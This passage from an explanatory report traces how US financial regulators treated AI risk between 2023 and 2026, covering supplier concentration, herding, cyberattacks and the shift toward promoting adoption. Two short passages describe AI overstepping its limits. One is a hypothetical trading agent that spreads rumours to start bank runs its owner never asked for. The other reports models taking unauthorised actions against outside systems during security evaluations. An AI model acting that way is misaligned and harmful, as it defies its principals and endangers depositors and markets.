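Firms with different trading strategies may still depend on the same AI or cloud company. The Financial Stability Board described the markets for specialised chips, cloud services and ready-made models as highly concentrated. This creates two dangers that need different remedies.

Everyone notices an outage at once, and the harm depends on how long it lasts and what firms were using the service for. A bank can manage for a week without a tool that summarises documents, but it may not manage an afternoon without its fraud checks, because it would have to choose between blocking customers' payments and letting fraud through. If many banks face that choice on the same day, shops and other businesses may not get paid.

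With a shared error, the service keeps running but gives bad answers. A supplier's update might make a model underestimate the risk of certain loans. Banks could make such loans for months before anyone noticed, and restarting the system would not take the loans off their books.

A large supplier may well be more reliable and better defended than anything a small bank could build, which is the best argument for concentration. But this mainly affects how often failures happen, not how many banks each failure hits. Suppose, for illustration, that ten banks all rely on a supplier with a 1 percent chance of failing on any day. The chance that all ten lose service that day is 1 percent. If five of them move to a second supplier that is just as reliable and fails independently, the chance that some banks lose service rises to about 2 percent, but the chance that all ten do falls to 0.01 percent.

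Much therefore depends on how quickly a bank can switch. Connecting to another company's model may take little time if the bank has prepared for it. But the bank has to check that the new model gives acceptable answers, and a bank that follows guidance on model risk cannot skip this step to save time. If hundreds of banks switch on the same day, the remaining suppliers may not have enough computing power for them. The second model may also run in the same cloud as the first, in which case a cloud outage would disable both.

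On the Atlanta Fed panel, Tatsat advised firms to use models from several suppliers for high-stakes work. That is sensible protection against outages, as long as the suppliers don't depend on the same cloud. It protects less against shared errors if Kim and colleagues and Ross and colleagues are right that capable models from different companies tend to go wrong in the same ways. A second model is easiest to switch to when it behaves much like the first, but then it is also more likely to repeat the first one's mistakes.

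### Attacks on the financial system

All three arguments concern financial firms' own use of AI. But outsiders can also use AI to attack the financial system, including banks that don't use AI themselves.

At the June 2024 conference, Michael Hsu, then acting Comptroller of the Currency, described a case that falls between the two. Someone tells an AI agent to make as much money as possible from trading and gives it few restrictions. The agent bets that certain banks' shares will fall, then spreads rumours to start runs on those banks, though its owner never asked for an attack. A rumour can bring down a bank that could otherwise have survived, because depositors who doubt the rumour still have reason to withdraw their money if they expect others to believe it.

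In 2024, the idea that an AI agent might do harm nobody requested was a thought experiment. According to *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026), by September 2026 advanced models had taken unauthorised actions against outside systems during security evaluations at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute. Those incidents did not involve bank runs, but they make the idea harder to dismiss.

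In a letter dated 28 August 2026, Financial Stability Board (FSB) chair Andrew Bailey told G20 finance ministers and central bank governors that the effect of frontier AI (the most capable models) on cyber risk was "the most immediate concern" for the financial system, as Wealth Professional's *Frontier AI is outpacing finance's defences, Watchdog chair warns G20* reported. He warned that these models could change the speed, scale and cost of attacks enough to undermine confidence across whole markets, according to the board's *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026).

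Supplier concentration makes this worse, because an attacker who disables one widely used supplier harms all its customers. Martin reported that Bailey told firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies" and to make sure they could rebuild essential systems and data from scratch. A bank's customers are inconvenienced if it restores its records within hours, but if it takes weeks, they may begin to doubt their balances, and customers of other banks may withdraw money in case their bank is next.

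Defenders can use the same tools. Cook noted in May 2026 that large technology and financial firms were already using advanced AI to look for weaknesses in their own software, and thought AI might even make financial institutions more resilient to cyberattacks. The outcome depends partly on whether firms can fix the weaknesses before attackers find them. A large bank with its own security staff has a better chance than a small one that has to wait for its supplier to fix them.

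## How critics, firms and later officials responded

Some critics thought the Council's decision to name AI as a vulnerability but recommend little beyond monitoring was far too weak. Many financial firms, and later the Council itself under a new Treasury secretary, worried more that caution would keep a useful technology out of finance.

### Calls for stronger action

Rohit Chopra, who ran the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, was one of the Council's ten voting members. In December 2023 he told Yellen that "it is not enough to draft reports" about cloud computing and AI, and that regulators must also act, according to Orrick's *FSOC report highlights AI, climate, banking, and fintech risks; CFPB comments* (2023).

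Chopra's complaint was strongest on suppliers. The Council's member agencies write and enforce the rules, and Chopra ran one of them, but a consumer regulator can do little about hundreds of banks depending on the same cloud company. Other agencies would need the power to examine that company, and not all of them had it. A footnote in U.S. Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services* (2024) records that the Council asked Congress to fix this in 2023 and again in December 2024. A year later, in FSOC's *2025 Annual Report* (2025), the Council asked for such powers for only one agency, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

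Two speakers at the June 2024 conference wanted specific limits. Lisa Rice, who led the National Fair Housing Alliance, called for testing AI systems before their release. Hilary Allen, the law professor who had warned about herding, argued for banning some uses.

Testing works well for the kind of harm a fair-housing group worries about. A lender can run a model on old applications and see whether it turns down similar people at different rates. Testing works less well for herding, because a model can behave sensibly alone and badly in a market full of other models, as the Gemini agent did in the simulated market. A ban doesn't require anyone to understand the model, which is an advantage if the model is opaque. But someone has to choose which uses to ban, probably before there is much evidence of harm.

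### The case for existing rules

At the same conference, Terah Lyons of JPMorgan Chase asked for clearer guidance, which is different from asking for weaker rules. A bank that can't tell whether its examiners will accept a model may not use it, even if the rules allow it.

Michelle Bowman, then a Federal Reserve governor, gave a fuller version of the industry-friendly argument in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (2024). She pointed out that existing rules on lending, privacy, cybersecurity and suppliers already applied to AI, and argued that regulators should look for gaps before adding new ones. She also argued that they should judge each use by its risks instead of treating everything called AI as equally dangerous. A tool that summarises reports for an employee to check is much less risky than one that decides who gets a loan.

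Bowman argued that caution about AI can also do harm. Between February and August 2023, banks and others filed more than 15,000 reports of check fraud linked to stolen mail, involving over $688 million in actual and attempted fraud. If regulators discourage banks from using AI to catch such fraud, customers suffer. Strict rules for banks can also create what Bowman called "a façade of safety", because they can push an activity into firms that face less scrutiny, and the risk may then return to the banks.

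That last point is a good objection to a ban that covers only banks, but a weaker one to a ban that covers everyone. Bowman prefers to judge individual uses, and a regulator who does that can still find some of them unacceptable.

In Paris six months earlier, Liang had also started from existing rules, but she raised the possibility that AI would create new links among firms that those rules might miss. Bowman listed suppliers, models and cyberattacks as risks that existing frameworks already covered well. That is plausible for one bank, but it doesn't address the risk of many banks making the same mistake.

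Another problem with looking for gaps first is that the search could take years, with no new rules in the meantime. Bowman acknowledged that regulators often lag behind banks in understanding new technology and compete with private firms for the same few experts.

Trade groups made their case in letters to the Treasury. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) urged regulators to recognise that financial firms had used AI for decades, to their customers' benefit. This is true and helps explain why AI needn't cause alarm, but most of that experience is with older techniques, such as statistical models for scoring loans. Regulators can learn little from it about a chatbot that invents facts.

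### What the 103 letters asked for

The Treasury received 103 letters in reply to its June 2024 request for information, from financial firms, technology companies, trade associations, consultants and consumer groups. It summarised them in the December 2024 report. (One of the report's two lead authors was a Treasury adviser named Liang Jensen, who is not Nellie Liang.)

The replies show that financial firms were already using older kinds of AI in almost every part of their business. Their use of generative AI was at an earlier stage. Respondents cited an IBM survey in which 78 percent of banks were using generative AI for at least one purpose, but only 8 percent of those were using it across the whole company. Firms were wary of using it in services that deal directly with customers.

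Many respondents wanted regulators to agree on a definition of AI. Some complained that the Treasury's definition was so broad that it covered traditional statistical models, an objection participants had also raised in Paris. Respondents disagreed about whether existing privacy laws were strong enough. Some wanted regulators to require lenders to use models they can explain and to look for alternative models that work as well but discriminate less.

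Many industry respondents asked for consistent federal standards, partly because they feared having to follow a different AI law in each state. But several insurance respondents, whose industry is already regulated by the states, said federal rules on their use of AI were unnecessary. By December 2024, 18 states and the District of Columbia had adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI from the national association of state insurance regulators.

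The Treasury made five recommendations:

- Governments, regulators and firms should keep working together on consistent standards.
- The Treasury and others should study gaps in the rules and possible harm to consumers.
- Financial regulators should look for improvements to their risk management frameworks and clarify what they expect.
- Firms and agencies should share more information about AI and develop data standards.
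- Firms should check that each use of AI complies with the law before they start, and check again when needed.

The last recommendation comes closest to what Rice wanted, although checking that a use is legal does not test whether the model works. None of the five recommendations was for a specific new rule.

The letters are poor evidence of what firms thought about the Council's main concern. Respondents raised financial stability, but the Treasury left it out of the discussion, explaining in a footnote that it had covered the subject elsewhere. However, some respondents suggested closer monitoring of dependence on a few AI suppliers. Liang welcomed the report as a way to encourage innovation while limiting risks, and left office the following month.

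### The Council's 2024 report

FSOC's *2024 Annual Report*, approved on 6 December 2024, again listed the use of AI in financial services as one of 14 areas of vulnerability. The Council grouped it with cybersecurity, outside suppliers and the market for US government debt. It recommended further monitoring so that policies would keep up with the risks without hindering efficiency.

By then the Council had set up a working group of agency staff to follow AI and assess whether oversight was keeping pace. The group took part in a scenario-based discussion, so the Council had at least tried the method Yellen suggested in June. The Council wrote that people from more than 75 organisations had attended the conference, and that many wanted risk management in proportion to the benefits of innovation.

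### From vulnerability to priority

Scott Bessent succeeded Yellen as Treasury secretary in January 2025. Under him, the Council approved its next annual report on 11 December 2025. AI was one of the report's four priorities, discussed in a section called "Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Promote Financial Stability". That section, the report's summary and Bessent's opening letter do not call AI a vulnerability.

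The Council had stopped organising the report around vulnerabilities altogether, rather than examining AI and finding it safe. In written Senate testimony in February 2026, Bessent (2026) said that earlier reports had described nearly every major market and sector as a vulnerability, and that the new format was "tuning out the white noise". Balavadze (2026), in *How FSOC Reframed Financial Stability in 2025*, a note for a consultancy, also saw a broad change, from mapping vulnerabilities to promoting growth and economic security.

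Bessent had a point, because the Council had listed 14 vulnerabilities two years in a row without any numerical threshold for inclusion, so readers could learn little from the label about which ones mattered most. But they learn even less about the danger when the Council calls AI a priority. It could do so because AI makes the financial system more fragile, because AI makes the system stronger, or because banks should use more of it.

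Most of the 2025 section is about benefits, such as cheaper services and loans for people with little credit history. The Council asked its members to watch for misuse by criminals and hostile states, cyberattacks, effects on jobs, and losses on investments in AI companies. The section does not mention herding or opacity, which the Council had given the most space in 2023, and it covers dependence on suppliers only as a problem for smaller firms.

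The 2023 label covered financial firms' use of AI, so including investments in AI companies changed the subject somewhat. A bank can lose money on loans to an AI company without using AI itself, and guidance on testing models would not prevent such losses.

In his letter, Bessent also argued for putting growth at the centre of the Council's work. When incomes rise, debts shrink relative to earnings and borrowers repay more reliably. This is correct if people don't borrow more. In good times they often do, and then growth can hide the build-up of leverage until prices fall.

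The Council described its AI working group as new, although a staff group with the same name had been meeting in 2024. According to the FSOC minutes for 11 December 2025, the group was to help agencies adopt AI themselves, find rules that hinder its responsible use by financial firms, and assess what AI investment and adoption mean for financial stability. Only the last of these tasks resembles the 2024 group's work.

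At that meeting Bessent warned against "a short-sighted focus on safety at all costs". He encouraged the agencies to eliminate rules that might discourage firms from experimenting with AI, and announced a series of meetings, partly to identify those rules.

### The roundtables of 2026

The Council's office and the Treasury's AI office held four roundtables, known as the AI Innovation Series, between March and May 2026. Banks, asset managers, insurers, technology firms and regulators took part. Each roundtable covered a different subject, and the Treasury published a summary of each.

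| Date in 2026 | Subject | One point that participants raised |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Strategy and governance | Failing to adopt AI can itself be a risk to financial stability |
| 7 April | Value and efficiency | Traditional ways of checking models are hard to apply to generative AI |
| 27 April | Cybersecurity and risk management | Suppliers may start using AI without telling the banks they serve |
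| 19 May | Financial stability and economic security | Regulators should not hold AI to stricter standards than people |

U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Concludes the Artificial Intelligence Innovation Series* (2026) quotes Christina Skinner, the official in charge of the Council's office, as saying the aim was to "facilitate AI adoption without compromising safety and soundness". The June 2024 conference had nearly the reverse aim of limiting the risks of AI without stifling innovation, which made innovation the constraint rather than the goal.

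The guest lists differed too. In 2024 the speakers included academics and a fair-housing group, and the public could watch online. Neither consumer groups nor universities appear in the Treasury's summaries of the 2026 meetings. In June 2026 the Investment Company Institute, which represents the fund industry, commended the Council for examining AI and financial stability (*ICI Letter to FSOC on Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability*, 2026).

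The most interesting new argument was that banks create a risk by *not* using AI. Participants made it at the first meeting, according to U.S. Treasury's *Roundtable on Strategy and Governance* (2026), and Skinner repeated it when the series ended. The argument is convincing for cybersecurity and fraud. If attackers use AI to find weaknesses and a bank doesn't, the bank is easier to break into, and the damage may spread to others.

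The argument doesn't extend very far, though. A bank that writes its credit memos by hand may have higher costs, but it does not make a shock worse. And if every bank rushes to adopt the same few models, supplier concentration and herding become more serious.

The request to treat AI no more strictly than people overlooks the risk that banks using the same model will make the same mistakes. Loan officers' mistakes differ, so a model that makes no more mistakes than they do may still be more dangerous to the financial system if many banks share it.

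Participants did raise some of the Council's older concerns. The complaint about suppliers, reported in U.S. Treasury's *Roundtable on Cybersecurity and Risk Management* (2026), implies that a bank may not know it depends on a particular AI model. Firms also wanted clearer expectations about their suppliers' suppliers, over whom they have little control. At the second meeting, some participants suggested a shared environment where firms could test AI tools under simulated market conditions, according to U.S. Treasury's *Roundtable on Value Generation and Efficiency* (2026). If several firms tested their tools there together, they might discover group behaviour that separate tests miss.

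### A gap in the existing rules

In 2024, Liang, Yellen and Bowman all cited model risk guidance as an existing safeguard. Regulators had revised that guidance by the third roundtable. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Roundtable on Financial Stability and Economic Security* (2026), Comptroller of the Currency Jonathan Gould said at the fourth roundtable that the guidance's expectations were not intended to apply to generative AI or agentic AI (systems that act with some independence).

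There were reasons for leaving out generative AI and AI agents. Firms had said that the usual methods of checking a model were hard to apply to generative AI, and that a person cannot easily supervise every step an agent takes. Making banks follow unsuitable instructions might produce paperwork without making anything safer. Some firms were already trying other methods, such as risk limits and constant monitoring, sometimes by other AI agents.

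But this weakens the claim that existing rules are enough. Consumer protection law and the rules on suppliers still apply, the guidance presumably still covers ordinary credit models, and banks may choose to test their generative models as carefully as before. For the newest kinds of AI, however, banks no longer have the main document setting out what regulators expected. Participants at the same meeting were still asking regulators to clarify their expectations.

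Outside commentators also disagreed in 2026 about how well prepared regulators were. Martin Baily and Lenny Mendonca thought regulators had the tools to prevent an AI-driven financial crisis, while Brian Judge thought the Federal Reserve was neglecting the danger.

Both views could be partly right, because regulators can have powers and not use them. The Federal Reserve has not ignored AI. Governor Michael Barr noted at the start of his November 2026 speech, *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (Barr, 2026), that it was his fourth in a year to be devoted entirely to AI. But speeches don't bind banks, so Judge's criticism is stronger if it concerns what the Federal Reserve requires of them. The revised guidance gives some support to that criticism and is some evidence against Baily and Mendonca's view.

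### Renewed worry in 2026

Officials became more concerned about AI during 2026, but not mainly about the dangers the Council had described in 2023. In her 2024 speech, Bowman had called discussions of AI's risks and benefits "frustratingly vague and amorphous". In her keynote at the April 2026 roundtable, she said AI tools were evolving much earlier than many people had expected and that both the risks and benefits had become clearer.

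*Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) reports that Bessent's own concern grew partly out of warnings about threats to US payment systems. Banks feared that advanced models could cause an outage that stopped them from sending money. This fits his February statement to senators that AI could be "a great tool" but also a risk "through state and non-state actors" (Morung Express, *AI emerges as new risk for US financial system*).

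The other worry was a crash in AI investments. The Council discussed rising investment in AI at its March meeting, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meeting on March 25, 2026* (2026). By July, the Treasury had drafted a report on how a collapse of the AI market like the dotcom crash would damage the economy, according to PYMNTS's *US Treasury Report Warns AI Bubble Could Trigger Economic Shockwaves* (2026). The draft contrasts with the Council's more optimistic 2025 report, though AI could be useful even if investors have paid too much for it.

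On 15 July the Council heard about its AI working group and the four roundtables. Staff also discussed AI's effects on jobs and capital markets, as well as cybersecurity, according to U.S. Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meeting on July 15, 2026* (2026). The published summary lists no new recommendation on AI, although the Treasury had said the roundtables would help it and the Council develop policy.

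*Amid protesters and a midterm, AI dominates Bessent hearing* (Williams, 2026) reports that both Democrats and Republicans raised worries about AI when Bessent testified to the House Financial Services Committee in September. The Council met again two weeks later. The official account, reprinted in *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), mentions technological innovation but not AI by name. The members judged the financial system resilient and approved a budget of $9.3 million for the coming year, less than the $11 million budget in 2024.
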